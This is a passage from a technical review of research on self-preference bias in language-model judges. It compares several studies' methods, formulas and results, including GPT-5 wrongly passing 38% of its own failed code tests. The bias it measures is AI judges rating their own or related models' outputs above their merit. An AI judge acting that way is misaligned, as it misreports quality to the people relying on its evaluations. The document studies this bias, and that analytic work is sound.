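Larger judges tended to keep more of their self-preference. Among the Qwen models on MMLU, the surplus rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. Llama-3.2-3B had a surplus of −12.6 points on the same questions, and Llama-3.3-70B had the largest of all 54, at 23.3. People usually choose large models as judges, so an average over all sizes understates the self-preference of the judges they use.

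Some of the significance results reflect sample size more than the judges' behavior. Qwen2.5-7B's surplus of 9.4 points on MATH500 narrowly missed significance with 29 examples, while Llama-3.1-8B's surplus of 1.0 point on MBPP+ was significant with 107. A judge whose surplus loses significance may therefore still be biased. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

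### What the 89.6% refers to

The best-known figure from the study, 89.6%, appears in three different claims. In the body of the paper, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the evaluator's uncertainty. In the official abstract, they write that the findings that remain significant cover "89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". In their summary for lay readers, they say the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

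The results support only the claim in the body of the paper, and only if it refers to an average of relative reductions. For each combination, Roytburg and colleagues divide the drop from the original rate to the surplus by the original rate. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the drop from 54.1 to 20.0 is a reduction of 63%. Without the four combinations that use news summaries, the plain average of these reductions is 89.5%, close enough to the paper's figure to suggest that the researchers calculated it this way. With those four, the average is 93.5%.

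The drop equals the judge's support for the proxies, so a reduction of 89.6% means that, on average, judges supported other models' losing answers about nine-tenths as strongly as their own. The surplus was positive in 33 of the 54 combinations, so the reduction does not mean that nine in ten reports of self-preference were false, although the lay summary comes close to that claim.

The reduction looks large because it is measured from the original rate, which counts every vote for a losing answer, as if an unbiased judge would never cast one. A judge that guesses between two answers would choose the losing answer half the time, and only eight of the 54 original rates are above 50%. Three hypothetical judges show how this starting point affects the percentage reduction.

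| Votes for own losing answers | Votes for losing proxies | Surplus | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 50% | 10 points | 83% |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 50% |

The judge in the first row guesses and had no self-preference to explain, yet it adds a reduction of 100% to the average. In the second row, all of the judge's excess over guessing remains after the control, and the reduction is still 83%. The judge in the last row is twice as likely to support its own bad answers as another author's. In a real case of this kind, Gemma-2-9B supported its own losing answers 43.5% of the time and the proxies' 20.6% on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

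Negative surpluses also raise the average reduction, because they count as reductions of more than 100%. If one judge's reduction is 50% and another's is 150%, the average is 100%, although the first judge kept half of its original rate. The average surplus in percentage points is easier to interpret. Without the news summaries, it is 4.8 points, with individual results from −12.6 to 23.3.

### When the proxy is wrong in a different way

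Matching answers on the gold label ensures that both lose to the same rival, but not that they are equally convincing. Suppose the correct option in a multiple-choice question is B, but the judge believes it is C. Its own answer and one proxy answer are C, and another proxy answer is D. If the judge gives any argument for C a 70% chance of winning and any argument for D 40%, its support for the two proxies averages 55%, which is 15 points below its support for its own answer. This surplus comes from the judge's mistake about the question rather than a preference for itself, because it would support C whoever wrote it.

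Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only proxies that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three benchmarks with checkable answers, Llama-3.3-70B had a surplus of 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B 7.9, with standard errors of about 2.4 points. The other eight judges were all below zero, some only slightly. So for the three large judges, a shared wrong answer can't explain the whole surplus, though the arguments for that answer could still differ in quality.

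They also ran the test with only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B again had a surplus of 7.9 points (standard error 3.8), and no other judge's surplus was more than one standard error above zero. Restricting the proxies leaves fewer comparisons, so this is weak evidence that the other judges are unbiased. The checks also come from a separate calculation that does not match the main results. With all proxies included, it gives Llama-3.3-70B a surplus of 4.4 points, whereas its three main results average 9.5.

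Pombal and colleagues ran a similar control on a newer judge. They compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only criteria that both models' outputs failed. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own outputs 1.30 to 1.46 times as often as those of GPT-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen3-235B. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the ratio was between 5 and 12, and no interval extended below about 3. Since both outputs fail the same criterion, its difficulty can't explain these gaps.

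A false belief could still look like self-preference, especially when the judge grades programs. If GPT-5 misreads a task, it may write code for the wrong task and then, as a judge, check the code against the same misreading. Another model's program may fail the same software test by returning a different wrong result, which GPT-5 would notice. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to compare programs that return identical wrong outputs.

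Many models can also make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues took criteria that every model's output had failed, so that any pass was an error, and measured how much five judges from different companies agreed in their verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. The judges therefore tended to pass the same faulty outputs, as one would expect if some faults are hard for all of them to detect.

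### Uneven losses and uncertain labels

A losing answer may be nearly as good as the rival's or far worse, but the gold label is a loss either way. Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between how often each judge and its proxies beat the same rivals. The proxies were therefore about as capable as the judges on average, but they may not match on a given question. If a strong judge's errors are subtle and a proxy's are obvious, the judge will choose its own answer more often than the proxy's, even if it does not favour itself.

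The opposite mismatch may explain GPT-4's result on news summaries. Its proxies were Llama-3.1-405B, Hermes-3-405B and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024, more than a year after GPT-4. Their losing summaries may have come closer to winning than GPT-4's own. GPT-4 voted for these summaries 67% of the time, even though each was worse according to the gold label. Its surplus of −17.8 points is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own writing.

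The gold labels for these summaries came from GPT-5.2. For general instructions, translation and truthfulness, the label was a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Pairs of these models agreed with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they disagreed fairly often. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may be biased and recommend human labels for future work.

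Mistaken labels distort the comparison most when the judge and its proxies differ in strength. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge's answers are truly better than the rival's in 80% of pairs, a proxy's are better in 40%, and one label in ten is wrong. Out of 100 pairs, the judge has 18 true losses and eight false ones, so 31% of its recorded losses are really wins. The proxy has 54 true losses and four false ones, so only 7% of its recorded losses are really wins. A judge that always picks the better answer would then support its own "losing" answers 31% of the time and the proxy's 7% of the time, a surplus of 24 points without any bias. Judges and proxies had similar win rates in the study, so an error this large is unlikely, but smaller ones could remain.

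### Confidence is not preference

Roytburg and colleagues also compared how certain the judges were when they voted. They used binary entropy, which is 0 when the judge is certain of its vote and 1 when it is evenly split:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Across judges and data sets, the average entropy of votes on the judge's own losing answers correlated at 0.85 with the entropy of votes on the proxies. The researchers say this supports their view that much of the effect comes from uncertainty rather than favouritism.

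However, entropy doesn't show whether a vote was for or against an answer. If a judge gives its own losing answer a probability of 0.9 and the proxy's answer 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 both times, although the surplus is 80 points. We would also expect a high correlation if some judges are more confident than others whatever they read. It is more useful to compare a judge's votes on questions it had answered well with its votes on questions it had answered badly. In 41 of 56 experiments, the votes were less certain on the questions it had answered badly, which fits the idea that a judge struggles to judge the same questions it struggles to answer.

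### Changing the judge instead of the answer

The opposite control keeps the answer and replaces the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) applied it to eight recent models: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, and two Qwen models. Each model answered 620 questions that practising physicians had submitted to a clinical search service, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The main measure of bias is the average rank an answer received from the other seven models, minus the rank its author gave it. If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it third, the bias is two positions.

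All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Ranking inflates this figure because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes other answers down, and their authors then seem to favour themselves more than they do. If all eight judges raise their own answers equally, a measured bias of 1.22 corresponds to a rise of about 1.07 positions.

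In the study, even the models with strong answers ranked them higher than the outside judges did. Random error can't easily produce this pattern. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, where 1 is best. It would seem to favour itself if outside judges put its answers at 6, but to undervalue itself if they put them at 2.

A belief shared by the judge and the author is harder to exclude. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy will recommend it in its answer, and may then rank that answer highly because of the same error. Outside judges without the error will rank it lower. The author may also be right where the outside judges are wrong, and without a gold label Ansari and colleagues cannot distinguish the two cases. Using proxies with the same wrong answer removes this difference in belief, while keeping the text fixed removes differences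 in writing quality.

Neither control removes familiarity, so the remaining preference combines a bias towards predictable text with any bias towards the judge's own authorship. Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving out proxies from the judge's own model family hardly changed the surplus. If familiarity mattered much, the judge should have favoured those proxies over the others, since related models tend to write alike.

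## Estimating quality without an answer key

Open-ended tasks such as writing a poem or a product description have no answer key, so researchers who study self-preference on them need another way to estimate quality. They have subtracted the verdicts of a panel of models, fitted regressions to human ratings, selected pairs of answers with equal scores, and had several judges evaluate the same text. Each method separates favouritism from merit only if some assumption holds, and all but the regression rely on other language models to judge quality.

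### Subtracting a panel's verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare two win rates for the same pairs of answers: the rate at which a judge picks its own answer, and the rate at which a panel of three other models picks it. They call the difference the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. (Chen, Wei and colleagues, who tested judges on MATH500 and MMLU, are a different team.) The score rests on a simple model of a verdict. Let δ be how much better the judge's answer is than the rival's, and b the extra credit the judge gives its own answer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and E stands for the average over all questions:

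$$\mathrm{DBG} = E\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A fair judge has b = 0 and scores zero, however good its answers are.

The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and decided by majority vote. The judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, so none of them were on the panel. Each judge compared its own answers with another model's on 500 examples from each of three datasets: AlpacaEval, German-to-English translation, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

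On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer over Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of pairs, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same pairs. From these two figures alone, either model could be the biased one. The panel provides a reference, giving Qwen 54.5% and Llama 45.5%. Subtracting the panel's figure from the one each model gave itself yields a DBG score of −2.2 points for Qwen and +4.5 for Llama.

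These differences are small for 500 examples. If a judge and the panel disagreed on a quarter of them, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, so Qwen's score is compatible with no bias.

The method assumes that the panel's average verdict is right to within a couple of points. To test this, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare Llama-3.1-70B's and Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 100 instructions. People preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, and the panel preferred it 66% of the time. The people and the panel agreed on 74% of the items, whereas two unrelated sets of verdicts with these win rates would agree on about 54%. This supports the panel in general, but the test is too small to confirm the precision the scores need, because with 26 disagreements in 100 items, the three-point difference has a standard error of about five points. The test also included no answers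 by Qwen or Gemma, so it can't show whether the panel overrates or underrates those models.

The same favouritism produces different scores against different rivals. Suppose b is 1. Between two equally good answers (δ = 0), the judge picks its own 73% of the time instead of 50%, a score of 23 points. If its own answer is far better (δ = 3), the rate rises only from 95% to 98%, a score of 3 points. The panel preferred QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, in 92.4% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, and QwQ preferred itself in 93.0%. It scored 0.6 points and could have scored at most 7.6, since it can't pick itself more than 100% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 4.8 points with a panel rate of 49.0%, but its higher score doesn't show that it favours itself more strongly than QwQ does.

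Ties also complicate the comparison with the panel. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed in more than 45% of pairs. The researchers counted these pairs as ties and left them out. In the remaining pairs, Claude chose its own answer 96.6% of the time, while the panel chose Claude's answer 88.0% of the time. If the 88.0% covers all the pairs, the comparison is unfair to Claude, because consistent verdicts are more likely where one answer is clearly better, and the panel might also have favoured Claude's answers more often on those pairs.

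### Why larger models score lower

DBG scores fell steeply as model size increased. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. But Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger models tended to vote for their own wrong answers more often when a rival was right. Both findings can hold because the DBG score averages over all pairs, while harmful propensity covers only pairs where the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right. Two invented judges, each with 100 pairs, show how one measure can fall while the other rises.

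| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer better | 20 pairs | 90 pairs |
| Picks its own answer when it is better | 12 of 20 | 87 of 90 |
| Picks its own answer when it is worse | 40 of 80 | 8 of 10 |
| Total votes for itself | 52 | 95 |
| DBG score | +32 points | +5 points |
| Harmful propensity | 50% | 80% |

With only ten bad answers to defend, the large model could not have a DBG score above 10 points.

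Guessing also contributes to the trend. A very small model loses nearly every comparison with a 70B model. If the panel gives it 5% of the wins but it picks winners at random when judging, it gives itself 50% and scores +45. Qwen2.5-0.5B could therefore score 41.7 without preferring its own work. A 70B model that guessed on the same pairs would score −45, so a falling DBG score may show only that larger models guess less.

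Guessing may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points before instruction tuning and 0.2 points afterwards. The base version had to learn the judging task from two examples in the prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that large models score lower because they judge better, which fits this account. The matched control used by Roytburg and colleagues removes guessing, and in their data the Qwen models' surplus on MMLU rose with size.

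### Regression on human ratings

A panel's win rate cannot show whether a judge is biased or merely lenient, severe or insensitive to small differences. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, handle these possibilities with a regression. It predicts the score that judge j gives to an answer by model m from the average human rating S of the same answer:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{answer by a relative}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

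Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The constant α is common to all scores, and δ is the judge's general leniency. The slope β measures how strongly the judge's scores follow the human ratings. The coefficient γ is self-bias, the extra score an answer receives when the judge wrote it, and λ is the extra score for answers by other models in the judge's family. The term η accounts for differences between the criteria, and ε is the error.

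In an example from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. An answer with a human rating of 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. If the judge's own answers are mostly poor, its average scores for itself and for others may be similar, but γ is still 0.25.

The researchers applied this model to nine LLMs that both wrote and judged answers: Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. They collected 5,364 answers to 596 prompts in November 2024. Three trained annotators rated every answer on completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source.

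GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had negative self-bias. All the GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own family, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small in absolute terms. Spiliopoulou and colleagues put the self-bias at roughly 0.02, where the judges' average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large, so the choice of judge could decide which of them ranks higher.

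γ measures self-bias only if the human ratings capture quality and people and judges share any other preferences related to authorship. Otherwise, if judges like long answers more than people do, that difference would count as self-bias, as it does in a comparison with human votes. The researchers' estimates hardly changed when they added a term for length, so length is an unlikely explanation, but they could not add a term for every feature of style.

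Noise in the human ratings is harder to dismiss, because it lowers the estimated slope, so γ includes part of the real difference in quality. Suppose a judge's scores follow quality perfectly and its own answers are 0.04 better than the others. If half the variation in the ratings is noise, the regression estimates a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, corrects for only 0.02 of the difference, and attributes the other 0.02 to self-bias, which is as large as the published effect. Agreement between the annotators was low by Krippendorff's alpha, 0.28 on average, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Alpha is strict when most ratings are identical, as they were here.

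This distortion would raise the measured bias of strong writers and lower that of weak ones, and the signs of the estimates for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern. But it can't fully explain the results, because Llama 3 8B's negative bias was largest on faithfulness, where people saw almost no difference between the models and the regression therefore had little real difference to miss.

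To check the human ratings, the researchers replaced them with scores from other models. For each model family in turn, they removed its judges and answers from the data and used its average scores as the measure of quality. The results stayed similar. Dropping the weakest models lowered the estimates slightly, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant.

The published intervals are probably too narrow because their formula treats errors as independent. The six ratings of one answer are likely to have correlated errors, as are the ratings of different answers to one prompt. They are also 90% intervals, so among nine unbiased judges about one would appear biased by chance.

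### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach keeps only pairs of equally good answers, so a fair judge should have no reason to favour its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval tasks. Both judges scored relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. The scoring cost $77.81, and the researchers estimate that human ratings would have cost at least $5,000.

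Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones by others, in both orders. The bias is the share of these pairs in which it picks its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs that other models wrote:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{own answer chosen in both orders}) - P(\text{target answer chosen in both orders})$$

For the baseline, the researchers designate one of the two answers as the target, and both answers must have the same score as the judge's own.

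A judge that can't recognise good answers might appear neutral, so Yang and colleagues also tested each model on 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, had a bias of −0.001, but only because its verdict nearly always changed with the order of the answers. The table covers the 13 models that passed.

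| Judge | Own answer chosen in both orders | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.499 | 0.399 | +0.100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.504 | 0.415 | +0.090 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
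| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.314 | 0.357 | −0.043 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.117 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

The 95% intervals for the two most extreme biases exclude zero, running from 0.259 to 0.350 for LongCat-Flash-Chat and from −0.270 to −0.183 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both biases kept their sign when the researchers varied the threshold for equality between 0 and 0.75. Across all 20 models, average quality showed no clear relation to bias. The results for individual task types are less dependable, because the paper gives Qwen3-235B-Thinking's bias on text generation as 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in another.

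Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their formula counts every pair of third-party answers twice, with each answer as the target once. A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders therefore picks the target in one of the two counts. This makes the baseline half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whichever answers it prefers, so it can't exceed 0.5.

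Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer. Its baseline is 0.5. If its own answers are always longer, it always picks them, and its bias is +0.5. If they are always shorter, its bias is −0.5. The judge ignores authorship in both cases. The negative biases in the table could therefore come from models that write in one style but prefer another when judging.

The pairs are also only approximately equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the threshold. If their errors were independent and roughly normal, the error in the measured gap between two answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.48 points. As a partial check, three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. The researchers had chosen these answers because their scores were close. The experts' groups agreed with the scores on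 whether a pair was equal in 79.8% of cases.

Errors of this size don't simply average out. Suppose one model's answers usually score 9 and another's usually score 8, but both score 8.5 on some question. If half the variation in each model's scores is noise, the best estimates of true quality are 8.75 for the first answer and 8.25 for the second. A fair judge would tend to prefer the first answer, but if the first model were the judge, this preference would be measured as favouritism. This may have raised the figures for LongCat-Flash-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.2, which both write strong answers. It can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also writes strong answers but has the most negative bias.

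### The same answer under eight judges

Ranking a fixed answer with different judges avoids the need for equal pairs. Ansari and colleagues did this in their medical study of September 2026, and they call their measure Answer Rank Bias. In the formula, r with subscripts k, q and j is the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer to question q, and J is the number of judges:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

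An invented example with eight judges and one question shows how this differs from a win rate.

| | Average rank from the seven other judges | Rank from its own author | Rivals it beats in the author's ranking | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong writer | 1 | 1 | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Weak writer | 7 | 5 | 3 of 7 | +2 |

The strong writer ranks itself above every rival, but this shows no bias because the others also rank it first. The weak writer loses most comparisons even in its own ranking, yet it is biased because it places its answer two positions higher than the others do.

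The next table gives the real results for each judge. The ranks follow from the win rates and mean ranks that Ansari and colleagues report. The judges also gave marks from 0 to 5 in the same session. The last column compares these marks and is positive where a judge marked its own answer higher than the other judges did.

| Judge | Average rank from others | Average rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias | Difference in marks |
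|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 positions is close to the maximum this measure allows, although it looks moderate in the table. The other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could only rank them about one position higher. The Qwen models could have moved their own answers up by five or six positions but moved them by less than one.

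The two bias columns can also disagree. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two positions higher. A judge that marks every answer severely produces this combination. The leniency term in *Play Favorites* corrects for such severity, and ranks avoid the problem because even a severe judge must put some answer first.

A second experiment used 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, with the same eight models as doctors and judges. The average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how many turns the judges saw. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first after two turns and last after eight. The share of rivals it placed below itself fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, as expected given its declining quality, but its Answer Rank Bias stayed positive, between 0.38 and 0.62.

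The method compares judges' rankings of the same text, but it doesn't control for differences in their tastes. A model may rank its own answer highly because it likes features common in its own writing, such as length. On the medical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions better on average. But models favoured their own answers to these questions less when the answers were longer than usual, and favoured their own consultations more when those were longer than usual, so a preference for length can't explain self-preference in both tasks.

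The study also suggests that judges favor answers from related models as well as their own. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average combines judges' rankings of their own answers with their rankings of a relative's. If judges had been neutral toward their relatives' answers, including those rankings would have roughly halved the effect, to about 0.6. If the two published averages cover the same judgments, together they imply that a model ranks its own answer about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other families do, and that its relative ranks the same answer about 1.2 positions higher.

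Most of the effect therefore appears even when the judge didn't write the answer. This fits a shared style or beliefs better than a preference for the judge's own writing. Roytburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that leaving out proxies from the judge's family made little difference.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses several judges to score the same texts in a translation benchmark. A model translates an English sentence into one of 29 languages and then back, and GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite score how much of the meaning survived. All three judges come from companies whose models are in the benchmark. Because each judge scores every text, the score it gives its own company's model can be compared with the other two judges' scores for the same text.

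Averaging the judges' scores reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. If one judge adds 0.3 points to a related model's score and the other two add nothing, the panel's average rises by 0.1. Personal taste also matters less here than in judging medical answers, since each judge compares two English sentences for meaning. On 300 translations, the panel's average score correlated at 0.78 with that of three professional annotators.

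### What the members of a panel have in common

In *M-GATE*, the three judges agreed with each other more closely than the annotators did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 versus 0.69). The judges may be more careful than people, or they may make the same mistakes as each other, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

A panel improves on its members only if their errors differ. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% of the time when they always err on the same items. If half of each judge's errors come from a flaw all three share and the rest are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time, and adding judges with the same flaw would not raise that above 90%.

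*Great Models Think Alike* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes are, after allowing for the overlap that their accuracy alone would produce. It found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Choosing the strongest models for a panel may therefore make its members less independent. The second finding means that a panel can favour one side of a comparison even if no member wrote either answer.

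Training data can create the resemblance. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on text written by another model. A judge favoured these models when it had written the training text itself or was closely related to the model that had. Leaving the judge's own family off the panel, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did, does not rule out such links, because developers seldom publish the sources of their training data.

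The panel's taste can make the DBG score understate or overstate a judge's bias. Suppose a judge likes and writes bulleted lists, and its true win rate by content alone is 50%, but it gives itself 60%. If the panel also likes lists and gives the judge 60%, the score is zero and misses the bias. If the panel instead prefers the rival's flowing prose and gives the judge 45%, the score is 15 points, although the true bias is 10. Drawing the panel from many companies helps only if those companies' models differ in taste.

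The same uncertainty affects a remedy that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, the models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately. The shared training may have reduced favouritism, but it may also have made the models write so similarly that neither had much of a distinct style to favour. Scores were also lower when the team rewrote both models' answers in one style.

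Human ratings would reveal some of the tastes that AI judges share, provided people don't also have them. Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the medical answers when Ansari and colleagues published.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Physicians could eventually settle whether a recommended dose is safe, but some of the tasks in these studies have no answer that experts could settle. The set that Yang and colleagues used includes a request to explain why landlords can be considered superior to their tenants, and a question about whether it is rational to believe things without objective evidence. One model might write the requested argument, while another might question the premise. Readers will disagree about which reply is better, even if none of them has overlooked anything.

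GPT-5 and Gemini must nevertheless score both replies for accuracy and logic. If they prefer the reply that questions the premise, a model that argues the case and rates that approach higher will appear to favour itself. With a different pair of scoring models, the same verdict might appear neutral. The measured bias is then the difference between the model's standards and those of the scoring models.

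That distance can still be useful, because a developer who plans to train a model on one judge's scores may want to know whether the judge rewards an unusual kind of reply. But calling it self-preference bias implies that the answers had a correct ranking and that the judge departed from it in its own favour. On contested questions, a stronger test would be whether the judge applies its own standards evenly, for instance whether it rates another model's reply as highly as its own when both take the same position with equal care.

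## Judging by checklists of single criteria

A judge that compares two essays has to weigh many qualities at once, and it may weigh them in a way that suits its own style. With a checklist, or rubric, the judge reads one answer and decides separately whether it meets each criterion, such as "contains no commas". Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges still favour their own answers in this format, where some criteria are objective.

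### Twelve judges and three benchmarks

Twelve models from 2025 each wrote answers and judged all the answers, including their own. They were GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B, and Qwen 3 at 4B, 30B and 235B. Each judge received a conversation and a single criterion, and returned true or false.

A program can check the criteria of two of the benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions about form. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each criterion is one software test. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by people, that range from accuracy to tone. No program can check these, so the reference was a majority vote of five of the judges: Gemma-3-27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

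### What a ratio of 20 means

In full, the ratio that Pombal and colleagues use is the following, where F(J, M) is the false-pass rate (the share of the criteria failed by model M that judge J marks as met) and S is the set of models outside the judge's family:

$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{F(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{M \in S} F(J,M)}$$

Dividing by the average corrects for general leniency, but the resulting ratio doesn't show how large the rates are. A judge that wrongly passes 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' has a ratio of 20 but a gap of only 1.9 percentage points. A judge that wrongly passes 60% of its own failures and 30% of others' has a ratio of 2 and a gap of 30 points.

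GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 20.15, and the gap was also large. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38.0%), compared with an average of 1.9% of the failed tests from the ten unrelated models. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures, but its ratio was only 1.71 because it passed 22.3% of other models' failures. GPT-5's ratio was so high because it wrongly passed very few of the other models' failures.

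The effect on GPT-5's score is modest. The model failed under 6% of roughly 5,800 tests, so 128 false passes would raise its score by about 2.2 points.

Very lenient judges have the opposite problem. On IFEval, Gemma-3-4B wrongly passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures.

### Results on the three benchmarks

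The last two columns give the false-pass rates behind the LiveCodeBench ratios.

| Judge | IFEval ratio | HealthBench ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.54 | 20.15 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 1.00 | 5.97 | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.78 | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 38.0% | 22.3% |
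| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 77.8% | 57.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 79.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.83 | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.06 | 0.96 | 2.21 | 28.8% | 13.0% |
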